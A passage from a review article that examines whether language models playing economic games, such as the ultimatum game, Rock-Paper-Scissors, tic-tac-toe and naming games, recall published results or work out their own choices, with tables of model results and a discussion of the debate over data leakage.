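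The models that mostly defected in the original game are more informative, because for them the new payoffs favour a different choice. Claude 4 with thinking went from 32 points to an average of 68, so the payoffs clearly influenced it. DeepSeek R1 rose only from 37 to 44, and it did hardly any better when the labels were also changed to Stag and Hare. The words Cooperate and Defect were therefore probably not holding it back by prompting the usual advice for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it may have expected its opponent to defect. These averages come from only five plays each, and the totals for Claude 4 with thinking under the new payoffs have a standard deviation of 33 points, so small differences mean little.

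Neither recall nor calculation explains Mistral Large's results. With the labels Cooperate and Defect, it earned nearly all the points available from cooperation in the original game, but only 66 of 96 when the payoffs made cooperation more attractive. A model that recalled a habit of cooperating should have kept cooperating, and a model that calculated from the payoffs had more reason to cooperate than before.

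### Rock–Paper–Scissors with a bigger prize

In ordinary Rock–Paper–Scissors, a win is worth 1 point, a loss costs 1, and the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time at random. Georgousis and colleagues raised the stakes for one pairing, so that Paper wins 3 points from Rock. The familiar strategy is then wrong. To find the right one, let r, p and s be the probabilities with which the opponent plays Rock, Paper and Scissors. The average payoff of each move is:

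Rock: s − 3p

Paper: 3r − s

Scissors: p − r

In equilibrium no move can be better than another, so all three expected payoffs must equal zero. This requires r = p and s = 3r, which gives 20% Rock, 20% Paper and 60% Scissors. Scissors becomes the most common move, even though it has no part in the 3-point outcome, because the larger prize makes Paper tempting and Scissors beats Paper.

Many models stayed close to one third for each move, as we would expect if they were recalling the familiar answer. An opponent could exploit this by always playing Paper, which would win an average of two thirds of a point per round, or 16 points over the 24 rounds. But solving for the new mixture is harder than comparing 33 points with 40, so a model might use equal probabilities because it can't find anything better, as might a person who had never read about the game.

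Scores are also a poor way to detect adaptation here. When two copies of a model play each other, one wins what the other loses, so their average score is always zero. Against an opponent that plays the equilibrium, every move earns zero on average. Georgousis and colleagues also look at how often models choose each move, but they expect a shift towards the moves with higher rewards. By that standard, a model that played more Paper would seem to have adapted, even though it should have played more Scissors.

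Their label change reverses the rule, so that Scissors beats Rock, Rock beats Paper and Paper beats Scissors. Choosing each move at random with equal probability is still correct, so the change can reveal recall only against a predictable opponent. A model that expects Rock and plays Paper out of habit will then lose. Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 remained fairly stable under the reversed rule, while Mistral Large and, to a lesser extent, DeepSeek R1 adapted later or less consistently. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had earlier used the same reversed rule in *EgoSocialArena*, but they combined the game with questions about altered physics and traffic rules in a single score, so the result for the game alone can't be separated out.

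### Forty-eight random games

A researcher can also remove the familiar answer. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 two-player games with random whole-number payoffs and two actions, called Circle and Square. In 12 games, each player had an action that was best whatever the other did, and six of these were social dilemmas like the Prisoner's Dilemma. In another 12, only one player had such an action. Twelve games had two equilibria in fixed actions, and the last 12 had an equilibrium only if the players randomised.

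The prompt was the neutral one from their experiments with action labels. The table shows the percentage of games in which two copies of a model played close to an equilibrium over 50 rounds.

| Temperature | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 | 0 | 17 | 42 |
| 0 | 46 | 4 | 27 | 54 |

These figures need a baseline. Suppose each player picks an action arbitrarily and sticks to it. One of the four possible combinations is an equilibrium in 24 of the games, two of the four are in 12 games, and none is in the other 12. Such a pair would be at an equilibrium in this share of games:

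(24 × 1/4 + 12 × 1/2 + 12 × 0) ÷ 48 = 25%

At the usual temperature of 0.7, only Qwen2.5-72B did better than that. The comparison is a little unfair to the others, because the criterion is strict. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos count play as close if its distance from an equilibrium is at most 0.1, so if both players should always choose Circle, each can choose Square in no more than 5% of rounds. A pair that played correctly nine times in ten would fail. The strict criterion may explain why Llama-3-8B did much better at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the random variation. Llama-3-70B still reached only 4% at that temperature.

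Qwen2.5-72B did best in the simplest games, those in which both players had a dominant action. At a temperature of zero, it solved all of them from the first round. It cooperated in at most 1% of decisions in the six random dilemmas, although it had cooperated in every round of the named Prisoner's Dilemma. It could evidently choose the dominant action when it had no famous game to follow.

No model came close to an equilibrium in the 12 games that required randomising. In five of these, at a temperature of zero, two copies of Llama-3-8B repeated the same pair of moves from the second round on, and one copy lost every remaining round, by up to 391 points in total. Memory of a famous result can't explain this, because the games had no famous results.

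Random games test how well a model plays when it has nothing to recall. Unlike games with reversed payoffs, they can't test whether it repeats a remembered answer that is now wrong. A model that does well in a famous game and badly in random ones may have relied on recall, but the famous game may also have been easier. The fairest comparison for the Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore with random games in which both players also have a best action.

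Benchmarks with adjustable settings are a compromise between famous and random games. *Competing Large Language Models in Multi-Agent Gaming Environments* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers eight well-known games with such settings, partly to avoid the leakage that affects fixed tests. The best of the 13 models it scored was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now long out of date. Not every new setting changes the right answer. In one game, players choose numbers from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. If the target becomes half the average, the answer is still 0, so a model that repeats the memorized answer will look as if it has adapted. If the target becomes one and a third times the average, the equilibrium at the other end, with everyone choosing 100, becomes the natural answer, and repeating 0 is a mistake.

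### Tic-tac-toe as a number game

Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, heavily disguised a famous game without changing its rules. In one version of tic-tac-toe, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is the same game because the numbers fit into a square with 2, 7, 6 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle and 4, 3, 8 at the bottom. Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three does. A harder version adds 5 to each number, making the winning total 30. Another turns the game into a story about crossing a river in three jumps.

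Six models played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. A program can solve tic-tac-toe completely, so the researchers could check whether each move was among the best available. They left out positions in which every legal move was equally good. The table shows the percentage of best moves in ordinary tic-tac-toe and in the version with a total of 30.

| Model | Tic-tac-toe | Numbers adding up to 30 |
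|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2 | 97.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 98.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 99.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 99.5 |

If these models had depended on remembered board positions, all of them should have played worse when the game was disguised. Two did, but three played slightly better and one played equally well. The two that got worse may have struggled with the extra arithmetic. The river story lowered the results of a different pair, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5, so no disguise made every model play worse.

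Rada and Lisý also checked how often summaries of the models' reasoning named tic-tac-toe. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the rate was nearly 100% when only the name and the markers had changed, but 26% in the version with a total of 30. The model still chose a best move 99% of the time in that version. A model can recognise a game without naming it, so the true rate of recognition may be higher. Rada and Lisý accept that they can't rule out that the models recognised the game and then relied on recall. Comparing moves for which the reasoning named the game with moves for which it did not would help.

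The disguise does not make the familiar answer wrong, so it can't detect a model that translates the numbers back into a familiar board and recalls the best move. It is better evidence about what causes the models' mistakes. Faulty memory of tic-tac-toe is unlikely to be the main cause, because the models made mistakes even in the ordinary game, where recall should have been easiest, and the mistakes did not consistently increase as recognition fell.

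### When failure is not recall

These results support the main objection to altered games, that a model may fail them for reasons unrelated to memory. It may misread the new payoffs, or read them correctly but fail to work out the best choice. Mistral Large cooperated less when cooperation became more rewarding, and Llama-3-8B kept losing games that nobody had published. If these models had failed an altered version of a famous game, researchers could easily have blamed recall of the original.

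Extra checks can separate the explanations. They are cheap to run, and they predict different results for a model that fails the ultimatum game in which rejecting pays 40:

| Check | Recall | Misreading | Weak calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask what accepting and rejecting an offer of 33 would pay | Correct | Often wrong | Correct |
| Ask it to choose 33 or 40 points, without any game | Chooses 40 | Chooses 40 | Often chooses wrongly |
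| Change the reward for rejecting to 20 or 60 | Threshold stays near 30 | Threshold moves erratically or not at all | Threshold moves, but inaccurately |
| Disguise the altered game | Fewer mistakes | As many mistakes or more | As many mistakes or more |

The questions about payoffs have to cover the altered rule, because a model that has memorized the standard ultimatum game could answer most other questions without reading the new rules. Even a model that answers correctly may not use the information when it plays, so it is useful to add the choice without a game.

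Disguising the altered game is the most direct check on recall, because it removes the cues but keeps the calculation the same. Georgousis and colleagues did this by changing the labels as well as the payoffs. Claude 4 with thinking earned 68 points with the new payoffs and old labels, and 96 when the labels were also new, as we would expect if the old labels had prompted a remembered habit of defection. This is only weak evidence, though, because each version was played five times and the totals varied so much. DeepSeek R1 barely improved, which suggests that recall was not the cause of its play.

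Where a model makes mistakes is also evidence, and checking this requires no new experiment. If a model is recalling the familiar answer, its mistakes should occur in particular places. Qwen3-32B made mistakes in two such places, accepting offers just above the human threshold and defecting only in the last round. It is hard to see why misreading would produce both patterns. Phi-3 and Llama 3.1 rejected offers unsystematically, which looks more like a failure to use the payoffs at all.

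A model that passes an altered game isn't bound to the familiar answer in that game, but it may still rely on memory when the payoffs are standard and nothing prompts it to check them. Altered games also become less useful once models can train on them. Bin Tareaf has published SILICA's code and transcripts, so future models may learn from them that rejecting pays 40 points and that the right threshold is just below that. Drawing a new reward for rejecting in each run would prevent a model from memorising the answer, and would let researchers test whether its threshold changes with the reward.

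## Do groups of models form conventions or recall them?

Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether language models that may have read about experiments on conventions reach a shared choice by influencing one another. In the ultimatum game, a researcher can change the payoffs so that the familiar answer becomes wrong, but a convention has no right answer to change because another shared choice would have worked equally well.

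### Twenty-four agents and a list of letters

The dispute began with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025, Science Advances). As in Bin Tareaf's version, agents meet in random pairs and try to match, here by picking the same letter from a shared list. Each agent gains 100 points for a match and loses 50 for a mismatch.

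Each agent's prompt shows its last five interactions, with both players' letters and the points. The prompt describes a game of 100 rounds between Player 1 and Player 2 and doesn't mention a group, although the partner usually changes from one interaction to the next. Rewards depend only on matching the current partner, so the agents get no reward for agreeing as a population.

The prompt also asks the model to think step by step, but the answer must start with the letter, and the program cuts it off after six tokens (short pieces of text). The agents therefore could not write out any reasoning before they chose.

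Flint Ashery and colleagues ran the game with three generations of Llama, each with 70 billion parameters, and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have replaced all four. With every model, groups of 24 agents reached consensus on one of ten letters. Three of the models did so by round 15, where a round is 24 interactions, and Llama 2 took longer. Llama 3 agents also reached consensus in groups of up to 200 and with all 26 letters of the alphabet.

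Some letters won more often than others, which the researchers call collective bias. To study it, they reduced the list to Q and M and ran each model 40 times. They also started populations in full agreement on one letter and introduced a committed minority of agents that always answered with the other letter. The table shows how large this minority had to be to switch all the other agents to its letter.

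| Model | First choices of M, before any interaction | Runs that settled on M | Minority needed to overturn M | Minority needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 | 49% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 51% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

The Llama 3.1 population switched from Q to M without a minority. The minority sizes for Llama 3 aren't directly comparable with the others because that test used 48 agents with a memory of three interactions and only three runs per condition.

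Claude's result is weaker evidence of collective bias than the article implies, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. Llama 3's result with the letters F and J is also weaker evidence than implied, since F won only 24 of 40 runs. But Claude's agents reached consensus in every run, even though they had no clear preference between Q and M and the winner varied, so something that happened during each run must have settled the letter.

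### How an even start leads to the same winner

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced Llama 3.1's choices through its first three interactions. The model repeated its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time after a mismatch.

If agents always followed these two rules, the population could never reach consensus from a mixed start. When an agent using Q meets one using M, they swap letters, so a population with 12 agents on each letter would always have 12 on each. Consensus therefore depends on agents breaking the rules, which they do more often once they have two interactions to look back on.

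Suppose two agents have mismatched twice, one playing Q and then M, the other M and then Q. If the model treated the letters alike, their chances of playing M next would add up to 1, because their histories are mirror images. The measured chances were 0.549 and 0.848, which add up to 1.40. Each such meeting therefore tends to shift the population slightly toward M, and the agents who change letter then influence their later partners.

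The researchers describe the bias as one that can emerge from individually unbiased agents, but the agents are unbiased only in their first choice. A single copy of Llama 3.1 already has the preference for M, and anyone could find it by showing that copy the right histories. The group produces those histories and turns a modest preference into 40 wins out of 40.

### Checks on wording and labels

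Flint Ashery and colleagues anticipated several objections:

- They shuffled the list of letters for each player at every interaction, so a preference for the first item could not help the agents agree.
- They asked comprehension questions about the rules, the history and the scores. Accuracy was nearly always above 80%, except that Llama 2 was poor at counting its own past choices.
- They rewrote the prompt as a narrative and as bullet points. Llama 3 still reached a biased consensus with both.
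- They replaced the letters with random strings of six characters, keeping only sets for which the model's first choice was almost perfectly even.
- They tested the version of Llama 3.1 that had not yet learned to follow instructions. With two random strings, its first choice was nearly even, but by the second interaction it chose one of them 63% of the time.

The random strings matter most because models can strongly prefer some options from the start. When Llama 3 could choose any letter of the alphabet, agents with no memory overwhelmingly picked A, so the population had little to negotiate before agreeing on A.

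None of these checks hides the type of game. Every version still includes the rule that two players gain by making the same choice and lose by making different ones, so a model trained on text about coordination games could still recognise it as one.

### The case for data leakage

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections. One is that the experiment's code builds in the result. They point to a line that reduces an agent's stock of words to the matching word after a match. The agent is then more likely to use that word again, so they call its later choice trivial.

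They also object that the models may already know how such games go. To test this, they gave fourteen models the game's rules, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. Most models identified a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted the global outcome.

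The strongest version of this argument requires only that a model learned general advice about coordination games in training, not that it memorised the naming game. If that advice was to stick with what works, every agent can apply it from its first interaction. The population may then converge, and someone who sees only the population can't tell whether the agents worked out the strategy or remembered it.

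The probe supports a narrower conclusion. Barrie and Törnberg acknowledge that the answer they print, from GPT-4.1, doesn't identify the naming game. The prompt also asks how the game will converge, which suggests that it will. Of the four models in the original experiment, only Llama 3 was among the fourteen probed in the same version, though a later release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also included. And as with any recognition probe, a model's ability to name a strategy doesn't show that the model used it.

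### What "observationally equivalent" means

Two explanations are observationally equivalent for an experiment if each possible result has the same probability under both. No result can then change the odds between them, just as a recognition probe can't if any capable model would pass it. Equivalence is a stronger condition than recall also being able to explain the result. It applies only to that experiment, so a different one might distinguish the two explanations.

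The claim of equivalence is plausible for consensus alone, because agents that recall a sensible strategy and agents that work one out could both converge at similar speeds.

Recall can't explain collective bias if it means reproducing the published result. In the standard theoretical model, equally good names are equally likely to win. Agents that reproduced that result with Q and M would settle on each letter in about half the runs, and the chance of all 40 runs ending on the same letter would be about 2 in a trillion. With each of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, all 40 runs ended on the same letter. General advice about coordination doesn't favour one letter over another, so Barrie and Törnberg couldn't explain the bias by saying that the agents recall only such advice.

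### Does the reply answer the objections?

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, don't deny that the code contains the update rule, but defend it as a standard part of the naming game. Their original data provide a better defence. The published description gives each agent a memory that keeps failures as well as successes, and the model could choose either letter regardless of its history. Repeating its letter after 99.4% of matches was therefore the model's own choice. The rule also treats all letters alike, so it can't explain why M kept becoming the convention.

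On data leakage, the reply makes several arguments that protect different results.

Flint Ashery and colleagues asked eight models, five times each, whether they were playing against one player or a whole population. All 40 answers were one player. This is some evidence that the agents reached consensus without acting out a known story about populations. But the prompt names a single opponent, Player 2, so the question mainly tests whether the model read the prompt. The reply overstates the evidence when it treats the answers as a strong sign that the models weren't using prior knowledge, because textbooks also discuss coordination games with two players.

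When asked, GPT-4.1 responded that rational players lock in their first successful choice for the remaining rounds. If 12 of the 24 agents locked in Q and the other 12 locked in M, the population would never reach consensus, and two randomly paired agents would match only 48% of the time. The agents did reach full consensus, so they can't have followed this advice strictly. They might still have recalled a more flexible version, such as repeating a choice until it starts to fail.

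**Recalling that groups form conventions doesn't reveal which name will win.** Suppose every agent knows that the population will agree on one of ten letters. Without a reason to favour a particular letter, two agents who have never interacted still match only 10% of the time. This is the reply's best argument. It defends the finding of collective bias and shows that knowing a consensus will form isn't enough to produce one.

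**Minorities can overturn a consensus.** According to the reply, agents executing the known best strategy would keep the winning letter, so a minority could not convert them. But advice to repeat a successful choice doesn't cover what to do when that choice starts failing, as it does when a committed minority plays a different letter. An agent with textbook knowledge might well switch. The reversals do rule out a fixed script in which the population moves toward one letter regardless of what happens.

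The size of the minority needed to reverse a convention is better evidence against recall. Experiments with people support a threshold of about 25%, and theoretical models give values between 10 and 40%. The language models' thresholds ran from 2 to 67%, far too wide a range for agents reproducing a published figure. The reply describes the reversals as matching predictions from human experiments and theory, but a close match would have made recall more plausible.

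**One population switched without a minority.** Llama 3.1 abandoned Q even though Q was earning every agent 100 points per interaction. This contradicts the advice that models give when asked, so it is good evidence that this model, at least, was not recalling that advice. The switch fits the claim of collective bias, because it was towards the letter that usually won. But it casts some doubt on the claim that the agents had formed a convention on Q, because a convention should persist while it works. The model's preference for M was evidently stronger than its tendency to repeat a success. After two matches on Q, it chose M about 1% of the time, whereas after two matches on M, it chose Q only 0.1% of the time.

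The untuned version of Llama 3.1 offers a test that neither side uses. Its training data presumably included most of what the tuned version had been trained on about coordination games. Yet after a match, it chose the same string again only 47% of the time for one of its two strings and 69% for the other. That training was evidently not enough to make it repeat a success consistently. The comparison isn't clean, because the tuned version saw letters instead of random strings, and a model without instruction training may not treat the prompt as a request for a move.

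The remaining dispute is partly about the meaning of "emergent". The reply uses the word for population-wide agreement that arises from local interactions without central direction. Agents following remembered advice could still produce that kind of agreement, as people do when they apply something they were taught. Barrie and Törnberg themselves cite research on economics students as a human parallel to data leakage. Recalled advice doesn't refute the claim that interaction selects a common letter, but the possibility of recall is still a serious objection to the claim that models invented their way of coordinating.

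Flint Ashery and colleagues also accept that leakage may spoil other experiments. In their informal tests in early 2024, most models described their choices in the ultimatum game as based on the existing literature.

### Agreement before anyone has negotiated

Bin Tareaf originally read his naming game as evidence of recall. He counts a convention as formed when at least 95% of the last 50 interactions match. Six models met this criterion after 50 interactions, the earliest possible point. He kept full records for five of them, and in all five, each of the first twenty interactions was a match on the first name in the list. A classical simulation, in which simple programmed agents build up and discard words, took a median of 2,076 interactions.

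But every agent saw the names in the same order, and the program replaced any unreadable answer with the name listed first. The agents could have agreed because they remembered the experiment, favoured that particular name, or favoured whichever name came first.

Bin Tareaf therefore gave each agent its own random order and replaced unreadable answers with a random name. Seven of eight models still formed a convention in every run. He reports that they took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long as before, but also that the time for one of them, R1-Distill, didn't change, so the slowdown seems to apply to the other six. The eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B, converged in two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long.

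The six slower models still settled on the same name as before, even though it was no longer at the top of the list. List position had helped them agree quickly, but it was not the only reason they agreed. R1-Distill agreed just as quickly as before but moved from A to E, so for that model the order of the list seems to have determined which name won.

The shuffled runs contain some negotiation, but not much. When a convention formed after 75 interactions, the last 50 counted towards it, so nearly all the mismatches must have occurred in the first 25. The average agent took part in only about two of those. The slowest of the five fastest models took 129 interactions, and its average agent took part in between six and seven before the last 50 began.

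Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled their lists from the start, so the flaw that Bin Tareaf corrected doesn't affect their results. His control adds direct evidence that agreement among copies of a model can easily look like a social process, or like memory of one.

### A preference shared by copies of one model

The 24 agents in these experiments are copies of the same model. If that model tends to choose a particular name, so will every agent, and they can agree without influencing each other or having any knowledge of coordination games. This shared bias is a third explanation for agreement, alongside negotiation and recall of the experiment.

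We can calculate how much agreement such a preference produces by itself. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities with which an agent with no memory chooses each name, then:

chance that two new agents match = p₁² + p₂² + … + p₁₀²

If two agents choose independently from ten equally likely names, they have a 10% chance of matching. If the model chooses one name 80% of the time and spreads the rest evenly, the chance rises to 64%. For twenty matches in a row to have a 50% chance without any influence between agents, the model would have to choose the same name about 98% of the time. Bin Tareaf's five fastest models must have been close to that rate when every agent saw the same list.

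A shared preference may well come from training data, since a model presumably learns from text which letters tend to come first. This isn't data leakage in the sense used here, because the model can prefer A to Q without having read about the naming game or its results. So if a model didn't recognise the game, that wouldn't show that its agents had negotiated a convention.

The explanations can also combine. In Claude's runs with Q and M, the agents had little shared preference, so the winning letter depended on what happened in each run. In Llama 3.1's runs, first choices were evenly split, but the agents showed a preference after certain histories only, and that preference decided every run. When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, their preference for A led to consensus almost immediately. All three populations reached consensus, and their final success rates would look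 the same.

Rewarding agents for choosing different names should help show whether they respond to the rewards. SILICA includes such a game, and Bin Tareaf takes its failure to reverse the finding as evidence that agents form conventions. If he means that agents still settled on one name, the result suggests the opposite. Agents who responded to the rewards would have spread out over the ten names, while agents with a strong shared preference would have kept matching and losing points.

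His tests with committed minorities show that a consensus can sometimes be overturned despite these preferences. Of nine models that formed a convention and completed the test, two gave it up when 20% of the population was committed to another name, and five did so at 30 or 40%. The remaining two kept their original name at every minority size tested, up to 40%. These percentages are rough because one agent is about 4% of a population of 24.

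### Larger groups and simpler agents

The three researchers who ran the original experiment studied collective bias further with the physicist Romualdo Pastor-Satorras in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025). Agents remembered their last five interactions, whether or not the names matched. With two names to choose from, an agent could have only 1,365 possible histories. The researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each name after every history, then used this table of probabilities to choose the moves in thousands of simulated games. The results agreed closely with games in which the model itself made each choice.

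A lookup table contains no information about the population or how the game is supposed to end, so recall of training data can affect the outcome only through the model's responses to those 1,365 histories. If the table treated the two words symmetrically, neither could win more often in the long run, so the whole collective bias must come from differences in how a single agent treats the words.

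Flint and colleagues tested four models with eleven pairs of words. With "her" and "his", populations of 24 Phi-4 or QwQ-32B agents tended to agree on "her", and those of GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 agents on "his", although their first choices were nearly the same. With "White" and "African", the share of GPT-4o runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% in the smallest of four population sizes to 100% in the largest. With "straight" and "gay", individual Llama agents leaned towards "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

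Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, could not have learned from any published experiment that its preference should reverse in groups of six. These results are therefore much stronger evidence than the original experiment that collective bias does not come from recall. They offer less support for the idea that groups choose their conventions freely, because in large enough groups the same word won every time.

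Chance matters more in small groups, where an early lead can spread before the model's preference has much effect. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) treats chance as a separate explanation from reasoning and bias. In its naming game, 24 copies of GPT-4o moved from mixed choices to agreement without explicit rewards. Barrie and Törnberg suggested that agents match the payoff description to what they know about coordination games. This game had no payoffs to match, so such matching can't be necessary for agreement, although the model may have recognised the task in some other way.

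Another design bears on the objection about the update rule because it separates the model's contribution from the program's. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), the program keeps each agent's list of words, and the model only answers yes or no when given a word. In the classical game, an agent that has the word on its list always drops its other words, and one that doesn't adds it. The model can depart from this by rejecting a word on its list, or by accepting one that isn't, in which case the program discards the whole list. Counting these departures shows how far the model's answers, rather than the programmed rule, shape the result. The same paper cites a study of agents on a grid in which rewording the prompt changed the strength of such effects but left the overall pattern much the same.

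Checks for letter preference have become more common, but they often stop too early. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) used 2,000 prompts without memory to look for an initial preference before running the game on networks of 16 agents. That would detect the preference for the letter A but miss the one in Llama 3.1 that decided all 40 runs, which appeared only at the third interaction. A better check would swap the two names throughout an agent's history and see whether its choice swaps too.

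### A game that no model has read about

Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the naming game would work, because a model could still recognise its structure even if the symbols were unusual. They consider inventing a new game, but point out that it would have to capture some human behaviour worth studying, and that researchers would then need to show that people behave the same way.

In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) proposed a procedure for such a test. Before running any model, researchers would commit to a game and search major public collections of training text to check that its payoffs and names don't appear there. This would stop them from blaming leakage afterwards for a result they disliked. The article is about why people and models play strategic games differently, not about conventions, and it reports no experiment.

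Bin Tareaf says that SILICA carries out this design and extends it to groups. That somewhat overstates the match, since SILICA alters five famous games and Teo asks for one that is absent from the training data. The kind of search Teo describes can show that a particular payoff table is missing from the collections searched, but not that a model has never read about a game with the same logic. For example, any new naming game that rewards two players for matching would still be a coordination game.

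For conventions, a more practical test would mix different models in one population. Flint Ashery and colleagues suggested this as future work, and the later results on "her" and "his" make it easy to design. If half the agents were copies of Phi-4 and half were Llama 3.1, the two halves would tend towards different words. They could reach full agreement only if at least one half gave up the word it would have settled on alone. The agents might still be applying remembered advice about coordination, but a shared preference could no longer explain their agreement.

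## When the claim is that models play like people

Many researchers who put language models into games want to learn about people. They repeat a published experiment with a model, find that it plays roughly as the human participants did, and conclude that it can stand in for people in experiments that nobody has run yet.

Data leakage weakens this kind of claim more than any other. Human proposers in the ultimatum game may offer their usual 40% because they want to be fair or because they fear that the responder will reject a lower offer. A model can offer 40% just because the published average was in its training data. That match is little evidence of what people would do in a new experiment. Suppose a new version lets responders turn down their own share without affecting the proposer's. Proposers who feared rejection will now offer less, while those who wanted to be fair will not. The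 new average depends on how many there are of each, which the remembered 40% doesn't show.

The dictator game comes close to this test, because the second player has to accept whatever the first one gives. In the human benchmarks that Bin Tareaf uses, people give 28% in the dictator game and offer 40% in the ultimatum game. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested ten leading models on both games, and only five offered more in the ultimatum game. A model that offers the same amount in both could still match people perfectly in one of them.

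### Does it matter where the match comes from?

Horton and colleagues would judge a simulation by its usefulness. They compare the simulated person to *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, which is also a flawed model of people but still helps economists think. On this view, a researcher who only wants to predict what people will do needn't care whether the model reasons, imitates or remembers, as long as the prediction is right. They suggest using models to explore many versions of an experiment cheaply and to decide how many participants to recruit, but they still expect researchers to confirm the results in experiments with people.

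This position is reasonable, provided the match holds on results that can't have been in the model's training data, as Ludwig and colleagues' no-leakage condition would ensure. One way to meet this condition is to use human data collected after the model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends.

But new data don't always contain a new finding. If a laboratory runs the standard ultimatum game next month, the average offer will probably be near 40% again, and a model that remembers the old average will predict it well. The model's forecast therefore needs a rival, such as the forecast that someone could make from published averages alone:

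improvement = 1 − (model's error ÷ rival forecast's error)

If the model misses by 4 points and the published average also misses by 4, the model does not improve on the average, even if a 4-point error looks small.

Findings that contradict the older literature are a harder test. Horton and colleagues used five models to simulate a 2024 experiment by Oprea on a well-known pattern in how people value gambles. Economists usually attribute the pattern to attitudes to risk, but Oprea found it even in choices that involved no risk, and argued that people were simplifying a complex problem. The simulations gave some support to Oprea's explanation. A model that repeated decades of earlier research should have produced results that favoured the risk explanation, unless its training data also included Oprea's article.

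### Leaking the human results on purpose

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) chose the 11–20 money-request game over the more famous game of guessing two thirds of the average because they wanted a game that models were unlikely to have memorised. Both games measure the same kind of step-by-step reasoning. To check this choice, they asked eight models to write out the instructions of each game, 100 times per model. The models reproduced the famous game's instructions in 75 to 100% of attempts, but almost never reproduced those of the 11–20 game.

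Earlier studies had found that models reason at least as many steps ahead as people in the guessing game. In the 11–20 game, however, over 1,000 separate sessions per model, every model except GPT-3.5 tended to ask for 20 or 19, which takes at most one step of reasoning. People most often ask for 17. GPT-3.5's answers were more scattered than people's. All eight distributions of the models' answers differed significantly from that of the 108 people in the original experiment.

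The contrast between the two games fits the idea that memory helped the models in the famous one. It isn't proof, because some models also misread the 11–20 game. Two versions of Claude 3 treated the bonus as going to a player who asked for one more than the other, not one less.

The stronger evidence comes from experiments in which Gao and colleagues gave the models the human results. They first gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 access to the original article, which moved the answers closer to the human distribution, though they still differed significantly from it. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on every human choice and reason reported in the article. After that, its distribution no longer differed significantly from the human one.

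Gao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o matches people in this last result because it reproduces the data they gave it, not because it reasons about the game as people do. They warn that the match can't be used to predict how it would play in a new situation. A variant of the game could test this. In one variant, a player who asks for 20 also earns the bonus if the other player asks for 11. People choose 19 more often under this rule, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, without extra training, didn't change their answers.

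These models are now old, and a newer one comes much closer to people. Bin Tareaf measures how far a model's answers would have to move, on average, to reproduce the human distribution. The distance is nearly 6 points on the scale from 11 to 20 for the smallest Qwen3 model and just over half a point for the largest, Qwen3-32B. The larger model may reason more as people do, or it may have learned the human distribution, which has been in print since 2012. Qwen3-32B is the closest match in the study, but it also shows the clearest signs of recall, since it is the model that began rejecting offers at the human threshold of 30 points when the payoffs called for a higher one.

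### Forecasts made before people play

A researcher can rule out leaked results by making the forecast before the human data exist. *General Social Agents* (2025), for example, registered its whole design, including the settings of the simulated agents, before any person played its new three-player games. Agents with prompts based on economic theory, tuned on data from related games, had an average error of 0.206, about 21% less than agents without tuning. A second set of tuned agents, whose prompts had no basis in theory, had an error of 0.264, slightly worse than the untuned agents. So tuning agents on old data does not by itself make them better at predicting new data.

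Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) make a much larger set of forecasts in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, but they report no human test of them yet. They started from a 2014 experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona played single-round games. Mutual cooperation always earned each player 10 points, and mutual defection 5. The payoff for cooperating with a defector ranged from 0 to 10, and the payoff for defecting on a cooperator from 5 to 15. These payoffs gave 121 games (11 × 11), including versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Snowdrift, and games in which cooperating is always the better choice.

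Three small open models played each game 20 times, with the actions called A and B.

| | Average cooperation | Correlation with people across games | Mean squared difference from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.89 | 0.031 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57% | 0.79 | 0.065 |
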